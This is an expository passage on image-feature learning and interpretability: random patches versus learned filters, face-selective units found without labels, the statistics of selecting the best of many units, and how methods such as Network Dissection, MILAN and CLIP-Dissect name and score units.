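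Coates and Ng say random patches work because a dictionary only has to "roughly tile the space of the input data". If every patch has a few filters near it, those filters respond strongly, and the classifier can use their responses to determine roughly where in the space the patch lies. K-means tiles the space by placing centroids wherever patches are dense. Copying patches at random also tiles it, since a random sample contains more patches from the dense regions.

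Random filters are spread evenly over all directions, including the many in which no image patch lies, so a given patch will usually be far from all of them. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, the closest of 1,600 random filters typically scores only about 0.3, as it did for an edge. If image patches were spread evenly over the roughly 11 effective dimensions implied by Thiry and colleagues' estimate, the closest of 1,600 filters copied from patches would score about 0.8.

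Two works from 2013 express a similar idea in terms of matrices. If the dictionary contained every training patch, the responses of all these filters to all the patches would form a large square matrix. A smaller dictionary keeps only some of its columns, and using them to approximate the full matrix is known as the Nyström method. According to *Pooling-Invariant Image Feature Learning*, columns drawn uniformly at random already give a good approximation, which would explain why random patches work, and clustering chooses somewhat better columns. *Why Size Matters* uses a bound on the approximation error to explain why accuracy grows with dictionary size and why a dictionary of fixed size limits what a linear classifier can achieve.

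Thiry and colleagues tested the role of image structure in a much more accurate system. It used 60,000 random patches as filters and an encoder that gives 1 to the nearest 40 per cent of them and 0 to the rest, and it reached 86.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. Replacing the patches with random numbers lowered this to 78.6 per cent. In a smaller system with 2,048 patches, taking the patches from ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the filters needed the structure of natural images, but not specifically of those in CIFAR-10.

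They also trained the filters of a 2,048-filter system together with the classifier, using the labels, and accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. In a one-layer system of this kind, copied patches were therefore about as good for classification as filters optimised for it.

### The soft threshold as one step of sparse coding

The soft threshold looks too crude to compete with sparse coding, but Denil (2013), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, showed that the two are closely related. Take the version of sparse coding that allows only non-negative coefficients:

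$$\min_{z\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\lVert Dz-x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k$$

Proximal gradient descent solves this by repeating two operations. It first moves the coefficients a step in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error. It then accounts for the penalty by subtracting $\lambda$ from each coefficient (for a step of size 1) and replacing negative results with zero.

Start with every coefficient at zero. The gradient of the error is then $-D^{\top}x$, so a step of size 1 sets coefficient $k$ to $D^{(k)}\cdot x$. After the second operation, the coefficient is

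$$z_k=\max(0,\;D^{(k)}\cdot x-\lambda)$$

which is the soft threshold with $\alpha=\lambda$. Adding the negative of every filter to the dictionary gives the version with polarity splitting.

In the two-pixel example, $\lambda=0.5$ gives the same problem as $\beta=1$, so the soft threshold row of the table is the first step towards the sparse coding row. That step ignores the overlap between filters and reconstructs the patch (2, 1) as (2.86, 1.52), which is much too large. Further steps of a suitable size would reduce A from 1.5 to 0.39 and C to zero.

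The triangle encoder is nearly the same thing. If it used squared distances and filters of length 1, its response would be

$$f_k(x)=2\max\big(0,\;D^{(k)}\cdot x-m(x)\big)$$

where $m(x)$ is the average dot product of the patch with all the filters. This is a soft threshold that adjusts to each patch.

Denil then ran several sparse coding algorithms for between one and 100 steps on a k-means dictionary, using CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Stopping after one step gave the best classification and the worst reconstruction. With many steps, two of the algorithms classified less accurately than they had with one, but Denil had tuned the settings for a single step, so this drop does not show that full sparse coding makes a worse encoder. The experiment shows that classification does not require accurate reconstruction. Since most of the learning algorithms in this pipeline choose their filters to reconstruct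 patches well, it is less surprising that those filters have so little advantage over copied ones.

Some advantage remained. Denil also tried whitened patches without clustering and random noise, and found that k-means centroids were uniformly better.

### Why random weights work at all

In the table above, random weights with the soft threshold still reach 73.2 per cent accuracy, about twice that of a classifier on raw pixels. Jarrett and colleagues had already reported in 2009 that a one-layer system with random filters reached 53 per cent on Caltech 101, compared with 54.2 per cent when the filters were trained.

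In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) gave an explanation based on pooling. They analysed a unit that slides one filter over a region, squares the responses and adds them up. They asked which input of a fixed overall strength makes this sum largest.

Any input is a mixture of waves, and sliding a filter over it multiplies each wave by the filter's strength at that wave's frequency. If a random filter has strengths 0.5, 2 and 1.5 at three frequencies, their squares are 0.25, 4 and 2.25. An input with all its energy in the second wave scores 4, while one that divides its energy equally between the second and third scores 3.125. The highest-scoring input is therefore a single wave at the filter's strongest frequency. Shifting the wave sideways doesn't change the score, because the filter is applied at every position.

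Saxe and colleagues proved that a single wave is the best possible input for a pooled unit whose filter wraps around the edge of the region. For ordinary filters, they proved that a single wave comes close to the best, and that the gap shrinks as the region grows. The result holds for any filter whose strongest component is not a uniform level of brightness. A pooled unit can therefore respond most strongly to stripes of a particular width and angle even though its filter looks like random noise.

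This is a problem for the description test, because a person might sort inputs by an untrained unit's pooled response, find stripes at the top and describe the unit correctly. The same person would probably find nothing to describe in a picture of the filter.

Sliding the same filter across the image accounts for part of the accuracy. When Saxe and colleagues used a different random filter at every position, accuracy fell by an average of 3.8 points on greyscale NORB and 1.5 points on greyscale CIFAR-10.

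Training still improved accuracy in all 11 layouts, which differed in filter size, pooling size and stride. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5 per cent and the best random one 53.2. The training included fine-tuning with labels, so the gap can't all be credited to unsupervised learning. Many trained networks also scored lower than random networks with a better layout. Saxe and colleagues suggest reporting the accuracy of random weights alongside that of trained ones, to separate the contribution of the architecture from that of learning.

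### When the dictionary is small

Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries. With 1,600 random patches, a few unlucky choices hardly matter, because other patches cover the same region. But if there are only 50, two near-duplicates take up a slot that a different patch could have filled, which can leave a common pattern with no filter near it.

In *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit used filter banks of about this size on greyscale images. On CIFAR-10, filters learned by sparse coding clearly beat a bank of 49 filters, 48 of them random. This fits the prediction, but the random filters were filled with random numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the learned filters would also have beaten copied patches.

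When whitened, hand-designed edge and blob filters did almost as well as the learned ones. Without whitening, they did worse than whitened random filters. In this case, whitening mattered more than whether the filters resembled recognizable patterns.

Rigamonti and colleagues disagree with Coates and Ng about sparse encoding. They found that plain dot products did at least as well as sparse codes, except when they added strong random noise to the images, where sparse coding raised accuracy from 60.3 to 63.5 per cent. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because plain dot products followed by polarity splitting are the same as soft thresholding with the threshold set to zero.

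*Spatially Aware Dictionary Learning and Coding for Fossil Pollen Identification* (2016) compares ways of choosing which image patches to copy into a dictionary. With dictionaries of 300 to 600 patches, carefully selected patches gave much more accurate species identification than randomly sampled ones. The selection favoured patches that together covered the pollen grain, with more of them in the regions that best distinguish the species. Choosing patches well can therefore improve accuracy with a small dictionary, even if no algorithm alters the patches.

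### What equal accuracy leaves open

Copied patches score nearly as high as learned filters, so a high score is not evidence that learning has produced meaningful units. A k-means dictionary that scores 79.4 per cent may contain excellent detectors of stripes, corners and grass, but it would score almost the same without them.

Equal accuracy between learned filters and copied patches does not show that the learned units are meaningless either. Suppose k-means learns a filter that detects stripes with 95 per cent precision, while the closest copied patch comes from a striped shirt with a button and reaches only 70 per cent. A classifier with thousands of other units can correct for the errors the button causes, so the two dictionaries may have the same accuracy even though one has a much better stripe detector. A copied patch may also happen to be a clean edge, which makes its unit as easy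 to describe as a learned one.

*On the Role of Shape Prototypes in Hierarchical Models of Vision* (Thomure, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2013) shows that a network can be accurate even when its features are not interpretable. The network's first layer consists of hand-designed edge filters, and its second layer compares the edge responses with stored patterns called prototypes. The experiment compares prototypes copied from training images with prototypes filled with random numbers, so it tests random patches against random weights in the second layer rather than the first. One task was to distinguish cars from planes and the other was to distinguish two particular faces, with the objects shown from many angles on natural backgrounds.

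With 4,075 prototypes, the two kinds performed almost identically at every level of difficulty. A large set might hide the weakness of individual prototypes, so Thomure and colleagues reduced the number to as few as ten and also tested each prototype alone. They still found no significant difference. Random numbers probably did so much better here than on raw patches partly because of the edge filters underneath.

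They then took the five prototypes of each kind that best distinguished the two faces and looked at the ten image patches that most closely matched each one. The copied prototypes matched recognisable parts of faces, even when those parts were slightly shifted or rotated. The patches that matched each random prototype had no obvious shape in common. A person could therefore describe the best copied prototypes but not the best random ones, although both kinds separated the faces equally well.

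The choice of random filters therefore matters for the control test. If a learned unit detects stripes better than the best of 1,600 filters made of random numbers, that is evidence that image structure in the filter helps. But a filter copied from a photograph has that structure too, so to show that learning improved the detector, the unit would also have to beat the best of 1,600 patches copied at random from photographs.

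## Whether a single unit can detect an object: the face experiments

In the systems described so far, a classifier combines thousands of units, so no single unit has to recognise anything. Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012), in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, removed the classifier and tested units one at a time to see whether learning without labels could produce a unit that detects an object.

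### Faces in 57 million patches

They downloaded the thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos, shrank them to 128 by 96 greyscale pixels, and cut out 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels at random positions and scales. Most patches showed clutter or part of an object. Human faces were the most common object, but far fewer than 57,000 patches, or 0.1 per cent of the total, contained a well-framed face.

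The system learns filters, pools them and then repeats both steps. First, gain-shape k-means learns 6,400 filters from whitened 8-by-8 patches, and these turn out to be the usual edges, along with some spots and curves. A second algorithm then collects similar filters into 128 groups. Each group $G_j$ responds as strongly as its best-matching member:

$$c_j=\max_{k\in G_j}|D^{(k)}\cdot x|$$

To build a group, the program starts with a random filter and adds every filter within a distance of 0.3 of any member. It stops when no more filters qualify or when the two most distant members are 1.5 apart. Each new member only has to be close to one existing member, so six steps of 0.3 are enough to link two filters at right angles to each other. A group can therefore contain an edge and copies of it at quite different positions.

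A 32-by-32 patch contains 16 separate 8-by-8 windows, so the 128 groups describe it with 2,048 numbers. K-means then learns 150,000 new filters from these descriptions, and the grouping algorithm again combines similar filters. Training took three days on 30 machines, and nearly all of that time was spent on the second-stage filters.

The test set contained tens of thousands of faces from a public collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, with some shifted and rescaled copies, and several hundred thousand images without faces. Each unit's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. A unit whose output didn't depend on the image would score roughly the share of faces in the test set, probably around 10 per cent.

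| Best detector of its kind | Area |
|---|---|
| One-layer unit, trained on the full data | about 45% |
| One-layer unit, trained on a face-rich set | 64% |
| Linear classifier on pixels, trained with labels | 77% |
| Second-stage group | 80% |
| Second-stage unit | 86% |

K-means learned the one-layer units from whole 32-by-32 patches. From the full data, it learned only edges and arcs. The score of 64 per cent came from a smaller collection with a higher concentration of faces, where a handful of centroids looked roughly like faces and acted as templates. The algorithm was the same, so the change of collection made these face units possible. This fits the k-means objective, which favours common patterns.

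Coates, Karpathy and Ng do not report how many one-layer units they searched, which matters somewhat because searching more units tends to find a better one.

### Why a template fails and pooling helps

A one-layer unit of this kind multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, so it responds strongly only if the light and dark areas fall on the right pixels. For example, suppose that in a strip of eight pixels, a "face" consists of two eyes, one in each half, and each eye is a light pixel followed by a dark one. The template is the first face in the table.

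| Strip | Template | Pooled halves | Sum of halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face: (1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Moved one pixel: (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0) | −2 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| Moved two pixels: (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 | 2, 2 | 4 |
| One eye: (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2, 0 | 2 |

The template responds more strongly to a single eye than to a whole face that has moved by one pixel. Changing the face's scale causes the same problem, because it moves the eyes and mouth by different amounts.

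Other weights can work for this small example. Weights that fall evenly from 7 on the first pixel to 0 on the last give 2 for all three faces and 1 for the single eye. But they only measure how far light pixels lie to the left of dark ones, so they also give 2 for the strip (1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which contains no eyes. A linear filter whose response to any possible pattern stayed the same wherever the pattern appeared would need the same weight on every pixel. It could then measure only average brightness, which the preprocessing removes.

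The pooled columns use three small filters in each half, one for each eye position, and keep the largest absolute response. All three faces now have the same description, and a threshold of 3 on the sum separates them from the single eye and the strip without eyes, which scores 1.

Pooling also changes what the next round of k-means can learn. In raw pixels, the three faces are different patterns, each a third as common as faces in general, and a centroid that averaged them would be a blur. After pooling, all three have the same representation, so one centroid can match them without error. Faces that were too rare and varied to get a filter may then become common enough to get one.

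Because of this tolerance, a strip with one eye moved and the other in place also scores 4, although the distance between the eyes is wrong. Pooling over larger regions would accept more faces but also more arrangements that are not faces.

The supervised classifier helps to show how much of the one-layer units' poor results came from lacking labels and how much from being linear filters on pixels. It was trained with labels but was still a linear filter, and Coates, Karpathy and Ng think it is probably the best possible one. Labels account for the rise from 64 to 77 per cent. The further rise to 86 per cent required a detector that was not linear in the pixels, and the second-stage unit achieved it without labels.

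The best second-stage units still preferred faces at a particular position and size. A group of them responded to faces over a much wider range, but scored 80 per cent on the test set. Coates, Karpathy and Ng suspect that the group is better than this score suggests, because the test faces vary less than those in the YouTube patches.

### A nine-layer network with face, body and cat units

Le and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the same year with a far larger network, trained on 10 million colour frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. Coates notes that a frame of that size is more likely than a small random patch to contain a whole object.

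The network repeats a block of three layers three times: filters that each cover a small region, pooling over 5-by-5 neighbourhoods, and contrast normalisation. It has about a billion weights, partly because filters at different positions do not share any. Training took three days on 1,000 machines and minimised, for each block,

$$\sum_i\Big(\lVert W_2W_1^{\top}x^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j(W_1^{\top}x^{(i)})^2}\Big)$$

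The columns of $W_1$ are the filters, $W_2$ reconstructs the input, and $H_j$ adds up the squared responses in pooling group $j$. Because of the square root, the penalty is lower when filters that respond together are in the same group. If two filters both respond with 1, the penalty is about 1.41 when they share a group and 2 when they do not. Training therefore adapts the filters to fixed groups, whereas Coates, Karpathy and Ng learned the filters first and grouped them afterwards.

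For each unit, Le and colleagues tried 20 thresholds and kept the most accurate one. Besides faces, they tested for human bodies and cat faces, which are also common on YouTube. The table gives the best unit's accuracy in per cent.

| Where the best unit came from | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Same network with random weights | 67.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
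| First layer of the trained network | 71.0 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| K-means, 30,000 centroids | 72.5 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| 100,000 patches copied from training images | 74.0 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| Trained network without contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Trained network | 81.7 | 76.7 | 74.8 |

For faces, the best copied patch beat both kinds of learned one-layer unit. The comparison is not quite fair to the learned units, because k-means had fewer candidates and worked on images reduced to 40 by 40 pixels, while a first-layer unit covers only 18 by 18 pixels of the frame. Still, it provides no evidence that one layer of learning produces a better face detector than copying does. The full network beats the best copied patch, a stricter control, for all three concepts.

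In the most informative control, Le and colleagues changed only the training data. They used a standard face-detection program to remove every image in which it found a face, then trained the network again. The best unit's accuracy fell from 81.7 to 72.5 per cent, so most of its advantage over guessing depended on faces in the training data.

The face test used faces from one collection and other images from ImageNet, so a unit could gain some accuracy by responding to a difference in framing or photographic style. In the body test, both kinds of image came from a single benchmark, and the trained network still beat copied patches by 8.6 points.

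*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) repeated the experiment with a network of 1.8 billion weights on only three machines. Its best face unit reached 88.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.7 for guessing and 64.8 for the best unit of a random network. A network with 11 billion weights did slightly worse on faces, at 86.5 per cent, and clearly worse on upper bodies, at 74.5 per cent compared with 80.2 for the smaller network, so having more units to choose from evidently does not guarantee that the best one will be more accurate.

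### How to judge the best of many units

After training, the researchers scored every unit on labelled images and reported the best face detector. They needed the labels to identify this unit, but the labels contributed little information. Picking one unit out of 150,000 takes about 17 bits, while a linear classifier on 32-by-32 patches has 1,024 weights to fit.

The best score among many units is also higher than a typical score, even if every unit is useless. Suppose 100,000 units answer at random on a test set of 40 faces and 40 other images. On average, a unit gets 40 answers right, with a standard deviation of 4.5. About one unit will get 59 right, which is 4.3 standard deviations above the average. That unit would score 74 per cent, as high as the best copied patch in the table above, but only about 50 per cent on new images.

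On a large test set, luck matters much less. Le and colleagues used 13,026 faces and 23,974 other images. Sort them by a unit's response and lower the threshold one image at a time, starting from a threshold so high that the unit never fires. Each face that crosses the threshold adds one correct answer, and each other image removes one. For a useless unit this running total is a random walk that usually goes down, and the probability that it ever reaches $d$ is about

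$$\Big(\frac{13{,}026}{23{,}974}\Big)^{d}\approx 0.543^{\,d}$$

Among $N$ useless units, we expect one to gain $d$ images when $N\times0.543^{\,d}=1$, which gives $d=\ln N/0.61$. For 100,000 units, this is 19 images out of 37,000, so the best useless unit would score 64.85 per cent instead of 64.80, even with a free choice of threshold. A million units would raise the gain only to 23 images. Le and colleagues chose both the unit and the threshold on the test images, which is bad practice, but luck cannot explain a score of 81.7 per cent.

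Units can be selective for faces without training, even when the selectivity is not due to chance. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, filled the deep network AlexNet with random weights and looked for units that respond more to faces than to other pictures, such as hands, flowers and chairs. They found an average of 250 such units among the 43,264 in the fifth layer, and almost none in the first. They used a significance level of 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests, so chance would give about 43 significant differences in the fifth layer, only half of them favouring faces. The units also preferred faces in four new sets of pictures, so their selectivity was not due to chance.

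This may seem to conflict with the random network in the replication, whose best unit barely beat guessing. But accuracy hides weak selectivity when most test images are not faces. Suppose a unit's responses to faces and to other images follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are some number of standard deviations apart. With the proportions that Le and colleagues used, the best possible threshold gives these accuracies:

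| Separation | Accuracy | Unit with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 64.9% | Best in the replication's random network |
| 0.6 | 67.0% | Best in Le and colleagues' random network |
| 1.1 | 73.6% | Best copied patch |
| 1.7 | 81.7% | Best in the trained network |

A unit with a separation of 0.3 responds more to faces on average, and with enough test images the difference would be highly significant, but the unit would still be almost useless as a detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the general problem that correcting for multiple comparisons removes only the easy false findings. Effects that are large compared with chance, but not compared with a randomised network, remain.

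The number of candidates matters for real selectivity too. If the separations of untrained units followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of 1,000 units would have a separation of about 0.6 and the best of 100,000 about 0.85. Testing on new images would not remove this advantage, because the units really do differ in selectivity. The best trained unit should therefore be compared with the best unit from an equally large control set, and both should get their final scores on images that were not used to select them. Le and colleagues' random network meets the first condition because it has the same number of units as the trained one.

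### Detecting something rare

A unit that has learned a real preference for faces may still not be a face detector in ordinary use. In the two-curve model, an accuracy of 81.7 per cent corresponds to a recall of about 69 per cent, with false alarms on about 11 per cent of non-face images. Precision is 77 per cent because more than a third of the test images are faces. If only 3 per cent were faces, the same unit at the same threshold would have a precision of about 16 per cent.

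In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) suggest a reasonable minimum for calling a unit an "object detector", which is that at some threshold it should respond to most images of the object, and most of its responses should be to that object. The second-stage unit with an area of 86 per cent under its precision-recall curve must meet this minimum on its own test set, because if precision were 50 per cent or less wherever recall exceeded 50 per cent, the area could not be more than 75 per cent.

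It is harder to tell whether the best second-stage group would pass on the YouTube patches. Virtually all the displayed patches that strongly activated it were faces, which suggests high precision at a high threshold but doesn't measure recall. Gale and colleagues showed that such a display can mislead when they examined AlexNet, which had been trained with labels. For one unit, 59 of the 60 images with the strongest responses showed monarch butterflies, but these were only 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection. At the threshold that best balanced recall against the false-alarm rate, more than 99 per cent of the images above the threshold showed something else. There were also 72 monarchs that did not activate the unit at all.

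## How interpretability methods score and name units

In the face experiments, the researchers chose a concept and searched for the unit that best detected it. Most interpretability methods work in the other direction, finding the concept that best fits a given unit. They give each unit a name and usually a score for how well the name fits, so researchers can count the interpretable units in a whole layer. The meaning of that count depends on how the method computes the score.

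### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method for image networks in *Network Dissection*. It requires images in which people have marked where each concept appears. They merged several such collections into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours, textures and materials to parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark exact pixels, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image. A program also gives every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

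The method tests a unit in four steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's response at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these responses exceed.
3. Enlarge each map of responses to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels of each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU:

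$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in picture $x$ that the method marks for unit $k$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set labeled $c$. The score is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and the method names it after the concept with that score. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector.

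If a collection has a million pixels, the method marks 5,000 of them for each unit. The table gives invented numbers for a unit that responds to stripes.

| Concept | Pixels with the label | Overlap | Union | IoU | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 4,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 0.200 | 30% |
| Stripes | 60,000 | 4,750 | 60,250 | 0.079 | 95% |
| Grey | 150,000 | 4,000 | 151,000 | 0.026 | 80% |

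The method labels this unit "pedestrian crossing", although only 30 per cent of the marked pixels show a crossing and 95 per cent show stripes. In a network that Bau and colleagues examined, the program similarly labelled a real fourth-layer unit "crosswalk", while a person had labelled it "horizontal lines".

### Why common concepts score badly

"Grey" fails in the example even though four in five marked pixels are grey. No unit could have passed for it. Let $q=0.005$ be the share of pixels that the method marks, $p$ the share that the concept covers and $o$ the share where the two overlap. Then

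$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{o}{q+p-o}$$

The score grows with $o$, which cannot exceed $q$. If the concept covers more than 0.5 per cent of the pixels, the highest possible score is therefore $q/p=0.005/p$. This maximum falls to 0.04 when $p$ reaches 0.125, so no unit can count as a detector of a concept that covers 12.5 per cent of the pixels or more.

The same formula gives the precision a unit needs to pass. Setting the score above 0.04 and solving for $o/q$, the share of marked pixels that show the concept, gives

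$$\frac{o}{q}>\frac{1}{26}\Big(1+\frac{p}{q}\Big)$$

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 9.1% | 0.055 | 74% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | cannot pass |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot pass |

The threshold is easy to meet for rare concepts and hard to meet for common ones. A unit can pass as a detector for an object that covers 0.5 per cent of the pixels even if twelve out of thirteen marked pixels show something else. This is far below the minimum that Gale and colleagues suggested for an object detector, that most of a unit's responses be to the object. A colour covers 9.1 per cent of the pixels on average, because every pixel is given one of eleven colour names, and at that coverage 74 per cent of a unit's marked pixels must show the colour. No unit can pass for a concept that covers more than 12.5 per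 cent of the pixels, as the most common colours probably do. Nor can a unit pass for a concept that covers less than 0.02 per cent, because nearly all the marked pixels have to lie outside it.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that enlarging the maps leaves exactly 0.5 per cent of the pixels marked and that every picture counts for every concept. The actual sums include only pictures with at least one label from the concept's category. This makes no difference for colours, because every pixel has a colour name. But only a minority of pictures have texture labels, and a unit that responds mainly to those pictures can have far more than 0.5 per cent of their pixels marked, which raises the ceiling in proportion.

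Bau and colleagues found that changing the 0.04 threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The counts are therefore better for comparing networks than for deciding whether a given unit detects the concept it is named after.

### Names for first-layer units

Bau and colleagues asked people to check the names their program gave to units in AlexNet, which they had trained with labels to recognise scenes. In an earlier study, raters had looked at the patches that produced each unit's strongest responses and written a short phrase for the unit. Units whose phrase other raters accepted counted as interpretable. New raters then saw 15 pictures per unit, with the active patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches, without knowing whether a person or the program had supplied it.

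| | First layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 194 of 256 |
| Acceptance of the human phrase | 82% | 91% |
| Acceptance of the automatic name | 37% | 71% |

The percentages cover only the interpretable units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes them as average shares of positive votes and breaks them down by type of concept. Of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer, 36 were for colours, 19 for textures and 2 for objects. The automatic names got 44 per cent of the votes for colour units, 26 per cent for texture units and none for object units. In the fifth layer, 114 of the 194 interpretable units were for objects, and their automatic names got 75 per cent.

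The low figure for the first layer is due more to the list of names than to the units. People could describe these units, and other people mostly accepted the descriptions. But Broden has no category for edges, so a unit that responds to a slanted edge gets the name of a texture, a colour or something else that contains slanted edges. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the list provides good names for only a minority of first-layer units. Still, raters accepted even the human phrases for texture units only 68 per cent of the time, so some of these units are hard for people to describe too.

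These were layers of deep networks, and there appears to be no published dissection of a one-layer unsupervised network. The first layer of AlexNet is probably the closest substitute, since supervised first layers learn similar filters. For a one-layer learner with a soft threshold, the threshold's exact value would hardly matter, because the method keeps the top 0.5 per cent of responses whatever their size. With the triangle encoder, about half of a unit's responses are above zero, so the method would examine about 1 per cent of the non-zero ones. The result would not be informative about the range test.

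Zhou and colleagues also dissected 12 deep networks trained without human labels on tasks made from the images themselves, such as colouring grey pictures or reassembling a picture from its pieces. The networks' fifth layers contained many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The colouring network, whose input was grey, had almost no colour detectors. The networks trained to reassemble pictures or to predict the sound that goes with a picture had some detectors for objects and parts. So learning without labels can produce object detectors in a deep network, but the training task strongly affects how many.

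### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of units were as interpretable as the individual units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of AlexNet, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer distinct detectors, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

The rotation removed no information, since the next layer could reverse it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the layers above. Accuracy on scene recognition rose from 50.3 to 51.9 per cent with the original units and to 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones. This result agrees with the argument that a linear classifier gives the same answers after a rotation. It shows that a network can lose most of its detectors with almost no drop in accuracy.

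Annotators in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns in random directions about as often as in single units. This seems to conflict with the result above, but the annotators looked only at the strongest examples. Zhou and colleagues show a rotated unit whose top patches consistently look like heads, but which overlaps with heads across the whole collection less than the best original unit does. Random mixtures can therefore do well on the description test and still be worse detectors than single units.

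A network trained with batch normalisation, which rescales the responses of each layer during training, had far fewer detectors than the standard network but slightly higher accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling acts like whitening and makes it easier for training to rotate the units. A one-layer learner still finds edges on whitened patches, so whitening need not have this effect there.

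### Free descriptions

A fixed list cannot name a unit whose concept is missing from it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, a method that writes its own phrases. It starts from the 15 pictures with the unit's strongest responses and highlights the active regions. People had described such sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks, and MILAN uses two models trained on their descriptions. One estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would use the phrase $d$ for the set of regions $E$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use it for any unit at all. MILAN chooses the phrase with the highest value of

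$$\log p(d\mid E)-0.2\,\log p(d)$$

The second term favours specific phrases. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for this set and 0.05 in general, while "dog faces" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.005. The scores are −1.70 and −1.47, so MILAN outputs "dog faces", although a person would be slightly more likely to say "animals".

MILAN's phrases were closer in meaning to human descriptions than Network Dissection's names were, scoring 0.31 to 0.38 on a similarity measure across four networks, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. But MILAN could make large errors. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and for a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes, it missed the cupcakes. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN depends on a special set of human descriptions, which limits the method outside that set.

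*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names units without needing people to describe them. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The method compares every picture in a large collection with each of the 20,000 most common English words, so each word gets a list of similarities, one per picture. It then averages the unit's responses over each picture and finds the word whose similarities best match those averages, giving most weight to pictures that activate the unit strongly. If a unit responds to zebras, striped shirts and window blinds, "striped" should match better than "zebra" because it fits all three kinds of picture instead of one.

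Each unit in the last layer of a classifier has a class name as its correct description, so these units can be used to check a naming method. In a scene-recognition network, Oikarinen and Weng's method found the exact name for 58 per cent of the units it could be tested on, compared with 44 per cent for Network Dissection with the same list of concepts. They also judged its descriptions a good match for 65.5 per cent of 500 units chosen at random from the whole network.

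The method has weaknesses when applied to edge filters. No single word means "vertical edge, left of centre", and averaging over a picture discards the position. Photographs of all kinds contain vertical edges, so a word such as "fence" or "skyscraper" may fit the averages better than a more accurate description. Oikarinen and Weng report that their method sometimes gives low-level units names that are too high-level.

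### Predicting a unit's activity from its description

Researchers usually have another language model describe the units in a language model and test the descriptions. *Circuit Insights* (2025) traces most of this work to a pipeline that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. GPT-4 read the passages to which a unit in the older model GPT-2 responded most strongly and described what they had in common. Then, given only that description, GPT-4 predicted how strongly the unit would respond to each token (a word or part of a word), a step researchers call simulation.

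The simulation score is the correlation between the real responses $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t(a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar{\hat a}$ are the averages. The table shows an invented unit that responds to amounts of money, with the predictions that two descriptions might produce.

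| | She | paid | 40 | dollars | in | 1999 | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real response | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| "Numbers" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.46 |
| "Amounts of money" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |

The label "numbers" scores lower because it predicts activity on the year, where the unit is inactive, and none on "dollars", where the unit is active. The score depends only on the relative sizes of the predictions, so doubling them all would not change it.

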